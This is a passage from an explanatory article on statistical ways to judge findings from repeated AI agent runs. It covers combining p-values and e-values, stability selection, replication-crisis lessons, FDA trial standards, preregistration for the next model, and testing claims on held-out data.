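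P-values from such repeats are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probabilities don't depend on their order. *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2021) proves this for repeated random splits of one dataset. Isolated runs of one unchanged agent with the same instructions and data are exchangeable for the same reason. If runs may not be exchangeable, perhaps because they came from different models, putting them in random order makes them so.

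*Combining exchangeable p-values* (Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas, 2024) uses exchangeability to sharpen almost all the standard rules for combining p-values. For the median rule, the researcher doubles the median of the p-values so far after each run, then keeps the lowest result. (With an even number of p-values, the median here is the lower of the two middle ones.) The same works for twice the average. Keeping the lowest result would normally raise the false-positive rate, but it doesn't here because Markov's inequality has a stronger form for exchangeable quantities that covers all the running averages at once.

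The gain can be substantial. In one of their examples, three mostly independent tests are run on a real effect. The ordinary median rule detects it 51% of the time and the sharper rule 62%. A single test chosen in advance would detect it 55% of the time. So combining three runs with the ordinary rule is slightly worse than running the agent once, and only the sharper rule makes the extra runs worthwhile.

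The disadvantage is that the result now depends on the order of the runs. If the first of the ten nap runs had given a p-value of 0.01, the sharper median rule would give 0.02, whatever came later. If the p-values had come in the order 0.4, 0.6, 0.01, 0.3, 0.01, 0.8, 0.5, 0.01, 0.7 and 0.2, it would give 0.60. Of the 120 possible sets of positions for the three small values, 72 lead to 0.02. The researcher must therefore either decide beforehand whether to order the runs by start or finish time, or shuffle them once at random. Gasparin and colleagues warn about a similar abuse of rules that use a random number, which a researcher could redraw until the result is significant.

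*Rank-transformed subsampling* (Guo and Shah, 2023) instead estimates how dependent the repeats are by running the whole procedure on many smaller samples of the data. This can detect more effects than rules built for the worst case, but it is only approximately valid and needs far more computing, which would be expensive if every repeat were an agent run.

### Averaging e-values

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. It is like the payout from a $1 bet against "no effect". If naps do nothing, the bettor can't expect to make money, and by Markov's inequality the payout reaches $20 at most 5% of the time. In general, if *e* is an e-value, 1/*e* is a valid p-value.

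A likelihood ratio is an e-value if the researcher specifies the alternative beforehand. Take the earlier study of ten matched pairs, in which the napper had the lower blood pressure in nine. If the alternative is that this happens in 80% of pairs, the e-value is

0.8⁹ × 0.2 / 0.5¹⁰ = 27.5.

Converting the e-value to a p-value gives 1/27.5, or 0.036, which is weaker evidence than the 0.011 from the direct calculation. E-values usually lose some power this way when there is only one test.

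E-values have the advantage of being easy to combine. Vovk and Wang (2019) show in *E-values* that the average of several e-values is always an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. They mention several analyses of one public dataset as a natural use, and ten runs on the nap survey are the same situation.

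If the runs report p-values, the researcher can convert them to e-values. One valid formula is *e* = 1/(2√*p*), which turns 0.01 into 5. The ten nap p-values become three 5s and seven numbers between about 0.6 and 1.1, and the average of all ten is 2.0. That is slight evidence for an effect and far below the 20 needed at the 5% level.

No particular number of runs has to agree, because the result depends on the average e-value. The finding passes if nine runs have an e-value of 0 and one has 200, since the average is 20, but it fails if all ten have an e-value of 5.

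Researchers can multiply e-values only if each one remains valid given the earlier results, as it does when it comes from new data. If ten reruns on the same survey each return an e-value of 5, the product is nearly ten million, though all ten may have repeated one lucky result. Their average is still 5. But a 5 from this survey can be multiplied by a 5 from a new one to give 25, which passes.

### Giving each run different people

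Some findings are choices from a long list, such as which of 1,000 habits are linked to blood pressure. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, designed a method for lists like this. It applies a selection procedure to many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that it selects in at least a share *π* of them. If the procedure selects *q* of *p* variables on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

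*q*² / ((2*π* − 1)*p*).

Suppose an agent selects 20 of 1,000 habits on a typical run. If we keep only the habits that appear on at least 60% of runs, at most two of them will be false on average. Raising the cutoff to 90% lowers that limit to 0.5. The formula gives no guarantee for a cutoff of 50% or lower, so it can't justify keeping a habit that appears on three runs in ten.

The bound comes from pairing each random half with the people it left out. If the agent selects useless habits no more often than chance, each has at most a 2% chance of selection in one half. Because the two halves contain different people, its chance of selection in both is at most 0.02², or one in 2,500. Across 1,000 habits, that gives an average of at most 0.4 useless habits selected in both halves. A habit selected in 90% of halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of pairs, so the average number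 of useless habits that reach 90% is at most 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5.

The agreement counts as evidence because the two halves share no people. Rerunning the agent on all 2,000 adults would not support the same calculation, however many runs agreed. But splitting the sample leaves only 1,000 adults per run, so each run will miss more real effects.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2, looking for genes linked to its output. They shuffled the measurements of all but six of the 4,088 genes, so any shuffled gene that a method selected was a false finding. A standard method with its usual settings selected 14 of them. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly, and a version that also randomised the selection procedure ranked all six above every shuffled gene.

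The bound assumes that the procedure does at least as well as guessing and that it treats all useless variables alike. The second assumption is doubtful for a language model, because its training text covers some habits much more than others. An agent might select salt intake in every half because textbooks mention it, regardless of the survey data.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by changing what the bound counts. Their bound limits the number of variables that pass the cutoff even though the procedure has a low probability of selecting them. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) notes that this differs from counting false selections. The method can therefore filter out an agent's erratic findings but not its consistent biases. If the agent is biased toward salt and selects it on almost every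 run, the bound doesn't count salt as an error, even if salt has no effect.

Shah and Samworth's bound holds for any number of pairs, even one, so two runs on separate halves of the survey can be enough for a guarantee if the researcher keeps only what both runs select. Using more pairs makes the result depend less on how the survey happened to be divided.

### Combining lists of findings

Knockoffs are another randomised method for choosing variables from a long list. For each real variable, a computer generates a fake one that relates to the other variables in the same way but has no link of its own to the outcome. A real variable counts as a finding only if it predicts the outcome clearly better than its fake. The number of fakes that beat their originals by the same margin indicates how many of the findings are probably false. But the fakes are random, so a second run can produce different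 findings.

Zhimei Ren and Rina Foygel Barber solved this problem in *Derandomised knockoffs* (2024) by averaging e-values. In each run, a selected variable gets an e-value of

*p* / (1 + number of fakes that win by the same margin),

and every other variable gets 0. (Strictly, these e-values average at most 1 across the list, not one by one.) The researcher averages each variable's e-values over the runs and keeps the largest *k* such that all of them are at least *p*/(*αk*). This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported, to *α*.

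Suppose there are 1,000 habits, the limit is 10%, and one fake wins in each run. A habit then scores 500 on each run that selects it. If eight runs of ten select it, its average is 400, which is enough if at least 25 habits average 400 or more. A habit selected on three runs averages 150, which is enough only if at least 67 habits average 150 or more. How often a finding must recur therefore depends on how many other findings the runs support. Ren lists finding better ways to combine discoveries from randomised analyses as an open research problem.

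An agent may also keep generating hypotheses indefinitely. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) cites language-model agents as one reason to control the false discovery rate over such a stream, and it also uses e-values.

### When the p-values are wrong

All the rules for combining p-values assume that each run's p-value is valid on its own. They account for dependence between runs but don't correct for an agent searching through multiple analyses within a run.

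Suppose naps have no effect, and on each run the agent tests 20 unrelated health measures but reports only the smallest p-value. It will report 0.01 or less on 18% of no-effect datasets (1 − 0.99²⁰). Each of the three p-values of 0.01 in the nap example should then count as 0.18, and Rüger's rule with *k* = 3 gives 0.61 instead of 0.033. If all ten runs search the same measures, they may all report the same chance result, and twice the median p-value would then be 0.02 or less on 18% of no-effect datasets.

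E-values have the same weakness. The largest of 20 e-values isn't itself an e-value, because its expected value can be as high as 20 when there is no effect. The average of all 20 is still an e-value, so an agent that logs every test could report that instead.

If the researcher can't see what the agent tried, treating the whole batch of runs as one test is safer. The researcher can shuffle the survey, as before, to make 19 datasets with no real link, and run the agent ten times on each. If the real data produce more positive reports than every shuffled dataset, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The agent can search the shuffled data in the same way as the real data, so its searching no longer makes the finding look stronger.

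The test also determines how many of a particular agent's runs must agree. Three positive reports in ten runs are significant if no shuffled set produces more than two, but not if one produces six. The test takes 200 runs, including those on the real data, and costs about $336 at $1.68 per run. The shuffling must preserve whatever else links naps to blood pressure. If older people nap more, for instance, the researcher should shuffle only among people of similar age.

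### When to stop

There is no standard number of repeats even for conventional randomised methods. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) reports that three to ten are usual for large problems, because each repeat takes so much computing. Guo and Shah combined 20 or 50 repeats in their experiments, and one of the estimates in Gasparin's thesis became stable only after about 40.

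A researcher can decide how many runs to do during the work, but only with a rule that allows it. With the sharper median or average rule of Gasparin and colleagues, if there is no effect, the chance that the combined p-value ever drops to 0.05 is at most 5%, even if the runs continue indefinitely. The researcher can therefore stop when the result stabilises. Hommel's correction doesn't allow this directly, because its multiplier depends on the total number of runs. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) provides a similar guarantee for e-values from exchangeable runs, so the researcher can stop as soon as their running average reaches 20. There is no such guarantee for stopping at the first run with a p-value below 0.05.

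A researcher looking for a proof can stop at the first one that passes a reliable check, but deciding when to give up is harder. After 60 failed runs at $1.68 each, the researcher can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%, which means a success would cost an average of $34 or more. That may be worth paying for a theorem but not for a minor improvement to a program.

For a statistical effect, a researcher might stop adding runs when the variance that the agent's analysis adds to the average is less than a tenth of the variance from the data. This would take four runs with Opus, seven with GPT-6.1 Sol and nine with GPT-6.1 Terra, based on the rough run correlations from Liu's experiment. Less consistent agents need more runs. After that, the money is better spent on surveying more people.

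A test can continue with new data. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses a company that tests a drug in one trial after another. The regulator multiplies the trials' e-values and approves the drug once their product reaches a threshold set in advance, which would be 20 for a false-positive rate of 5%. That rate holds over the whole series, however many trials the company runs. After each trial, the company weighs the cost of another against the chance that it will lead to approval, and stops if it isn't worth the money.

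## What did the replication crisis teach about when to accept a result?

In the early 2010s, psychologists began to repeat published experiments systematically and often failed to get the original result. Researchers in medicine and economics had the same difficulty, which became known as the replication crisis. The debate produced ways to judge a finding from a handful of successes and failures, and it showed that some common ways of counting them are misleading. These lessons don't apply directly to reruns of an agent on one survey, because replications use new data.

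### The chance that a reported finding is true

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis had given a reason to expect trouble in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). The chance that a finding is true depends not only on its p-value but also on how plausible the claim was before the study. Suppose that researchers in a field test *R* true hypotheses for every false one. When a study reports an effect, the chance that the effect is real is

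power × *R* / (power × *R* + false-positive rate).

If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, each has a 10% chance of being true before testing, and *R*, the ratio of true to false hypotheses, is 1/9. A conventional test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate detects 80 of the true hypotheses and wrongly supports 45 of the 900 false ones, so 64% of the 125 positive results are correct.

The table shows the same calculation with the error rates Liu measured for Claude Opus 5.5 on simulated stock data, before and after Liu added the instruction to use a 5% significance level.

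| Procedure | True hypotheses supported | False hypotheses supported | Share of positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional test (5%, 80%) | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% |
| Opus by its own standard (34%, 74%) | 74 of 100 | 306 of 900 | 19% |
| Opus with the 5% rule (3%, 45%) | 45 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 63% |

The extra sentence would remove 29 true findings and 279 false ones. The 279 is uncertain because Opus's real false-positive rate under the rule could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The share of findings that are correct could therefore be anywhere from 83% down to 38%.

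Nobody knows the prior probability exactly either, and it strongly affects how many positive results are correct. If half of the hypotheses were true, 94% of the conventional test's positive results would be correct, but if only one in 100 were true, 14% would be. Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 genetic variants, of which perhaps ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that just passes the 5% threshold has about a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten. An agent that invents and tests thousands of hypotheses is probably closer to this search than to a trial of a promising drug.

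Ioannidis then added a term for bias, *u*, the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive, for instance by exploiting forking paths. If *u* is 10%, the conventional test's share of correct findings drops from 64% to 39%. The share also drops if several teams test the same hypothesis and readers hear only that at least one succeeded. With ten independent teams and no bias, it drops to 22%.

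### An objection to the calculation

Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland (2007), in a response subtitled *Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that many published claims are false but denied that the argument proves most are. One objection was that the formula treats every significant result alike. For a standard two-sided test with 80% power and a 10% prior, a p-value of 0.049 makes the claim only about 21% likely to be true, while a p-value of 0.001 makes it about 92% likely. The 64% is an average over all such results, so a reader who knows the p-value can make a more accurate estimate.

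They also objected that the answer depends largely on the bias term. Even for a study with no sampling error, the formula never gives a probability above *R*/(*R* + *u*). With a 10% prior and 10% bias, that limit is 53%, so no single study could make the claim much more likely than not.

Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with any p-value as the threshold, and that even without bias most findings from small or non-randomised studies would probably be false. This answers the complaint about p-values if readers use the stricter threshold. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about bias, because the right value of *u* depends on the kind of mistake. An agent that tries 100 independent analyses of pure noise has only a 0.01% chance of finding a p-value below 0.000001, so a fixed bias of 10% is too pessimistic about very strong results if the only problem is that the agent tried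 many analyses. But if the agent has misread a column, it can get a tiny p-value when there is no effect, and the limit of 53% is more realistic.

Goodman and Greenland also disputed the claim that findings are less reliable in popular fields. More studies produce more false positives but also more true positives, so the share of false findings among all the studies needn't rise. It rises only for someone who hears about one success and not about the other attempts, such as someone who reads only the best of ten agent runs.

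### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

*Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), the best-known test of replication, reports attempts to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications found one. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from about 0.40 to 0.20.

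DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded SCORE, a much larger project that covered business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications found a significant effect with the original pattern for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counted once. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

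For about 10% of the papers, the replication found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. That is more than chance would normally produce if there were no effect, so some of the failures probably come from real differences between the two studies or from a mistake in one of them. The rates also may not hold for these fields as a whole. The project drew its papers at random, but researchers had the means and interest to start on only 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers.

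Results hold up much better when researchers reanalyse the original data. Miske, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues study this kind of check, called reproducibility, in a companion paper, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). In a separate project, Brodeur and colleagues re-examined 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals and found that more than 85% of the claims were reproducible (*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, 2026). When they varied the analysis, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published one.

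The typical effect kept nearly all of its size in new analyses of the old data, but well under half of it in SCORE's replications. The two projects studied different papers, and Saunders points out in *Half the Building Is Still Standing* that Brodeur's date from 2022 and 2023, after journals had introduced many of their strongest transparency rules. Better research may therefore explain part of the gap. But we should expect a gap anyway, because new analyses of an old sample share its chance errors. Ten agents reanalysing the nap survey would share that survey's errors in the same way, because they, like Brodeur's teams and unlike Tyner's, are working from the original data.

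The Center for Open Science, which ran SCORE, is now building tests of how well AI agents can judge and carry out replications, with human experts as a comparison.

### When a failed replication means little

A replication that finds nothing is strong evidence against a claim only if it would probably have found a real effect. Suppose an initial study makes it 64% likely that naps lower blood pressure, and a new study finds no significant difference. If the new study had 30% power, it would find nothing 70% of the time if the effect were real and 95% of the time if it were not, so the probability that naps lower blood pressure drops only from 64% to 57%. With 95% power, the same result would reduce it to 9%.

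The power of a study depends on the true size of the effect, which researchers don't know. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6%, but Tyner and colleagues calculated this using the effect sizes in the original papers, which the winner's curse tends to inflate. A study needs about 330 people to have 99.6% power to detect a correlation of 0.25. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size will detect it only 44% of the time. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that are smaller than the original papers claimed.

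Low power also makes a count of successes hard to interpret. If an effect is real and ten replications each have 30% power, we should expect three to succeed. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, extended Ioannidis's formula to such counts. They assumed independent studies with a 5% false-positive rate, no selective reporting and prior odds of one to ten. If at least three of ten studies find an effect, the claim is 90% likely to be true when each study has 80% power, and 74% likely when each has 20%.

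These figures apply when a reader knows only that at least three of the ten studies succeeded. If exactly three did, the same assumptions give a 66% probability that the effect is real with 20% power, but less than 1% with 80% power, because studies that powerful would almost never miss a real effect in seven of ten attempts. A rule based only on whether enough studies succeeded doesn't take the failures into account.

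Even with two studies, counting significant results can create a conflict where there is none. Suppose one nap study finds that blood pressure is 6 points lower and another finds that it is 5 points lower, each with a standard error of 2.9. The p-values are 0.04 and 0.08, so by the usual standard the replication has failed. Yet chance could easily explain the one-point difference between the estimates, and together they are stronger evidence for an effect than either is alone. Counting can also hide a real conflict. If a huge replication finds a significant reduction of 0.1 points, it counts as a success, even though the original claim of 6 points was badly wrong.

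### Better ways to judge a replication

Pooling the two estimates avoids the false conflict. The researcher averages them, weighting each by one divided by its squared standard error, so that more precise studies count for more. The two nap studies have equal weights, so the pooled estimate is 5.5 points, with a standard error of 2.05 and a p-value of 0.007.

Pooling has a serious weakness, however, because journals mostly publish significant results. The original estimate is therefore likely to be too high, and the pooled average keeps part of that error. If the original study was small and the replication is large, the replication gets more weight, which reduces the problem. If they are the same size, a reader may do better to trust the replication alone.

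In *Small Telescopes* (2015), Uri Simonsohn proposed a test that doesn't average in the original estimate. Suppose an astronomer with a small telescope reports a new planet, and a much larger telescope finds nothing there. Some object too faint for both may still exist, but the astronomer can't have seen it with the small telescope. Simonsohn asks in the same way whether the original study was big enough to detect an effect of the size that the replication suggests. The test has three steps:

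1. Work out the effect that the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting.
2. Estimate the effect from the replication.
3. If the estimate is significantly below the 33% mark, conclude that the original study offered no good evidence for an effect.

With a standard error of 2.9, the original nap study had a 33% chance of detecting a reduction of 4.4 points. Simonsohn recommends a replication with 2.5 times as many people, which would have a standard error of about 1.8. If the replication finds a reduction of 1 point, the upper end of its 90% interval is 4.0, which is below 4.4, so the original finding fails. If it finds 2 points, the upper end is 5.0 and the test can't rule the original out.

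Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to the SCORE replications. The table shows six of them.

| What counts as a success | Papers that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The pooled estimate is significant | 75% |
| The replication passes the small-telescopes test | 69% |
| The new estimate is in the range predicted from the original, allowing for error in both | 51% |
| The replication is significant with the same pattern | 49% |
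| The new estimate is inside the original's confidence interval | 39% |
| The original estimate is inside the replication's confidence interval | 29% |

The pooled estimate gives the highest rate partly because it includes the original studies, almost all of which were significant. The small-telescopes test is lenient for a different reason: it counts a replication as a success even when the result is too imprecise to rule anything out. The strictest criteria require the original to have got the size of the effect right, so they also fail a study whose replication found a larger effect. Someone who wants to know whether naps help at all can reasonably use a different criterion from someone who wants to know how much they help, but both should choose their criterion before seeing the replication.

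### Two successful trials

For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually asked for two successful clinical trials before approving a drug. A trial conventionally succeeds if the drug beats the alternative with a one-sided p-value below 0.025. A useless drug passes one such trial 250 times in 10,000, and two in a row about six times in 10,000 (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*).

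The calculation assumes that the company ran exactly two trials. If it runs more and needs any two to succeed, the protection weakens quickly.

| Trials of a useless drug | Chance that at least two succeed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 8.8% |

Two successes in ten trials protect against luck no better than one success in one trial, so the FDA also looks at the failures. Its draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), says that all relevant trials should count, and that a sound trial which rules out a meaningful benefit can cast doubt on positive ones. A researcher who shows two positive agent runs without mentioning eight negative ones hasn't met the two-trial standard, even if each run used new data.

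The results must also be independent. The FDA warns that two trials with the same design can share a flaw, and says that positive results from two different designs may be more persuasive. Likewise, an agent that forgets to adjust for age in the nap survey could find the same false effect in a second survey of new people. Analyzing the second survey differently would protect against both this mistake and an unlucky sample.

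The rule also rejects some effective drugs. If each trial has 80% power, an effective drug passes both only 64% of the time. The benefit of a second trial depends heavily on how promising the drug was at the start, as the table shows for trials with the same power.

| Prior chance that the drug works | After one success in one trial | After two successes in two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
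| 10% | 78% | 99% |
| 1% | 24% | 91% |

This is the main point of dispute over the change in US policy. In February 2026 Makary, then head of the FDA, and Prasad, then a senior official there, announced that the default would be one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works or results from similar drugs. They argued that two trials made sense when developers knew little about the substances they tested, but that today's biology often gives good reason to expect an effect. They also put the cost of a single trial at $30 million to $150 million. The upper row of the table supports them, because for a drug that already has an even chance of working, the second trial adds about three percentage points to the probability that it works. For a drug that is unlikely to work, the claim that it does is probably false after one successful trial and probably true after two.

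The draft guidance, which followed in June, allows for this. It states that the usual threshold may be too weak for a single trial when the prior probability is low, and that a looser one may be acceptable in some cases, such as serious diseases without good treatments. One trial with a stricter threshold can protect against a chance result as well as two trials can, but it doesn't protect as well against a flaw in how the trial was run.

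The change is smaller in law than it sounds, because Congress has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017, new drugs were most often approved on one study. But the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), thinks the guidance may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA leaders also raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

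Public comments on the draft closed on 22 September. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the results were "exceptionally compelling", and in September 2026 their leaders argued against a rigid one-trial default, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (2026).

### Committing to a plan in advance

The error rates in the calculations above hold only if researchers don't choose the analysis after seeing the results. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publish a plan in advance that gives the hypothesis, the outcome, the rules for excluding participants and the statistical test. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan.

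The safeguard is meant to prevent cases like Brian Wansink's. His laboratory at Cornell University became famous for findings about eating, including that larger plates make people eat more. Investigators later found that the laboratory had often divided and reanalysed its data until a result was statistically significant, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

Preregistration works because the researcher commits to a plan before the data exist. That safeguard is missing when an agent analyzes an existing dataset. A researcher could run the agent on the nap survey a hundred times, pick the instructions that produce an effect, register them as the plan, and then "carry out" the study. The registration would be genuine and the result would match it. Reruns take so little time and money that not much would discourage a researcher from doing this.

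The same thing can happen when researchers use a released language model as a measuring instrument, as in the earlier food diary example. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* therefore proposes that researchers commit to a model that nobody can use yet. They develop their procedure on current models, then register it with a list of eligible model families and a rule for choosing among new releases. When the first eligible model comes out, they run the registered procedure on it and report the result.

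### Does waiting for a new model help?

To test the idea, the researchers used two questions whose answers they knew. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written. They took the answer to be none, because the reviews predate widely available language models. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, and the answer was about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on models from four companies. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day as the lower-calorie one in at least 53% of the diaries.

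Most hacks failed on the next model released (17 of 23 for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries). The researchers also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20. Only one of seven configurations that had worked on the previous model worked on Grok 4.20.

These rates should be compared with a baseline, because some configurations will cross the bar on any new model. In the paper's full results for the diaries, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) crossed it. Configurations that had succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time, so picking a successful one gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage. For the reviews, the baseline was 12% and the repeat success rate was 26%, which suggests that some prompts push different models in the same direction.

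The threshold for the diaries was also low. Tossing a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach 53 about 31% of the time, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59. Many of the "hacks" may therefore have been small random deviations, which would be unlikely to recur anyway. It is less clear whether the method also blocks strong hacks.

The protocol doesn't seem to make real effects harder to detect. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that people did eat less on the second day, the next model detected the effect about as often as a repeat with the same model did. The delay is also short, with a median of ten days from a random registration date to the next model release. Waiting without registering would offer little protection, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that worked as a hack.

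A dishonest researcher could still register many plans in private and reveal only the one that succeeded. Some registries limit this by blocking near-identical plans or making every plan public after a set time. Choosing the most promising configuration also helps a dishonest researcher a little, although the protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks in tests of that strategy.

For the nap survey, the more important limit is that a new model would still analyze the same data. Suppose an agent finds the effect only among men over 60, and the researcher registers that analysis for the next model. The new model will get the same result from the same 2,000 responses. If the plan instead lets the new model choose the analysis, the result is just one more rerun. To test the effect, the researcher would have to register the analysis and then survey new people.

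## What test should a machine-made finding pass before it is accepted?

Surveying new people is expensive, but a researcher can get part of the benefit by hiding some of the existing responses from the agent. The agent can search the rest freely, and the researcher then tests what it finds on the hidden responses, using a fixed procedure that the agent can't influence. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) defends this division of labour for agents that look for patterns in share prices. Liu's instruction to use a 5% significance level also reduced false findings, but it left the agent to judge its own work.

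### Search on one half, test on the other

For the nap survey, the basic design has three steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the researcher picks 1,000 of the 2,000 adults at random and stores their records where the agent can't read them.
2. The agent runs as often as the researcher likes on the other 1,000. The researcher then freezes one claim, including whom to leave out, what to adjust for and which test to use.
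3. The researcher carries out that analysis once on the hidden records and accepts the claim if the p-value is below 0.05.

If naps have no effect, the claim will pass at most 5% of the time, whether the agent tried one analysis or 10,000, because no one used the hidden records to choose it. The recurrence rate no longer affects the error rate. A researcher can submit a claim that appeared on three runs in ten, or on only one, and use the recurrence rate only to decide which claim to test. If the researcher freezes three claims instead of one, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by three, not by the number of analyses the agent tried.

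Splitting the sample in half reduces statistical power. If a one-sided test on all 2,000 adults would have detected the effect 80% of the time, the same test on 1,000 will detect it about 55% of the time. Splitting also can't correct a flaw that both halves share, such as a failure to adjust for heart disease.

### When held-out data are used twice

Suppose the claim fails, and the researcher tells the agent, which revises the claim and tries again. The hidden records have now influenced the search. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading this can be. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin toss, so no rule could predict the label correctly more than half the time.

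Their simulated analyst kept a variable only if it correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and by more than a small minimum in each. About one useless variable in 20 passes this seemingly careful test by luck, which leaves about 500. A simple rule that combined 500 such variables appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out records because the analyst had already used those records to choose the variables.

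Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks, for instance, how accurate a rule is, the program compares the answers from the training data and the held-out data. If they are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out records. If they differ, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new data. In the experiment, this method removed the false accuracy, and the analyst could still find a good rule when 20 of the variables did predict the label. However, the experiment used looser settings than the mathematical guarantee requires.

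A researcher can also reduce the risk of lucky passes by telling the agent only whether each claim passed. Ten such answers can come in 1,024 sequences, and in the worst case a claim chosen after seeing them is 1,024 times as likely to pass by luck. But if the agent must stop at its first success, all the answers before a new claim must be failures, so only one sequence is possible. The researcher then only needs to divide the threshold by the number of attempts allowed. With a threshold of 0.05 and 20 attempts, a claim would need a p-value below 0.0025.

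Reusing test data often does less harm than the worst case suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) points out that improvements on heavily reused machine-learning benchmarks have mostly carried over to new test sets. To study why, the researchers had one agent search using validation data, while a second had to reproduce the result from only a short prompt and the training data. A trick that works only on particular records is hard to convey in a short prompt. But the researchers could steer the same agents into overfitting by giving them access to the validation records, so those records are worth hiding even if the agent sees some scores.

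### Counting every test

A stricter solution is to give each claim its own held-out records and count every test. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes software that does both. Its method, LORD, treats the false discovery rate as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget and each discovery restores some, so the p-value threshold rises after discoveries and falls during a run of failures.

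In a worked example with a 5% limit, the first claim has a p-value of 0.00009 and passes its threshold of 0.00027. The second has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but fails the required 0.0025. The agent can't test a claim without updating the budget, because the only function that runs tests also makes the update. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of findings were false when every test used the 0.05 threshold, compared with about 1% with the software.

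A separate component runs the agent's code in an environment where the held-out files don't exist, so the code can't open them even with the exact path. This works only for private data, since an agent could reload a public dataset from a software library. The released version also doesn't yet connect this component to the main program.

Testing each claim on separate records uses up data quickly. With 1,000 held-out adults and five claims, each test would have 200 people, and the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be more than twice as large as with all 1,000. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that detecting a difference half as large takes four times as much held-out data. The paper's system also keeps an error budget, but it uses the large p-values to estimate how many of the tested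 claims have no real effect, and adjusts its threshold accordingly.

### Filtering a list of findings

If an agent returns a list of claims, the researcher can test them together. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how much of such a list is likely to be false. They had agents look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and another was to find requests for which an image generator favours cats of a certain colour.

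The researchers tried five common search methods, ranging from asking the model about itself to having an agent keep a research log and follow up its own results. All five relied on the agent's judgment of what counted as a finding. The researchers retested each finding with 100 new queries and estimated average false discovery rates of 40% to 95%, depending on the method. Rates on single tasks ranged from 8% to 100%.

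They then added a filter. The agent spends half of its queries on the search, and the other half go to testing the claims on its list. The researchers convert each p-value to an e-value. For *K* claims and a false discovery rate of at most *α*, the filter finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th largest e-value is at least

*K* / (*αk*),

and accepts the top *k* claims.

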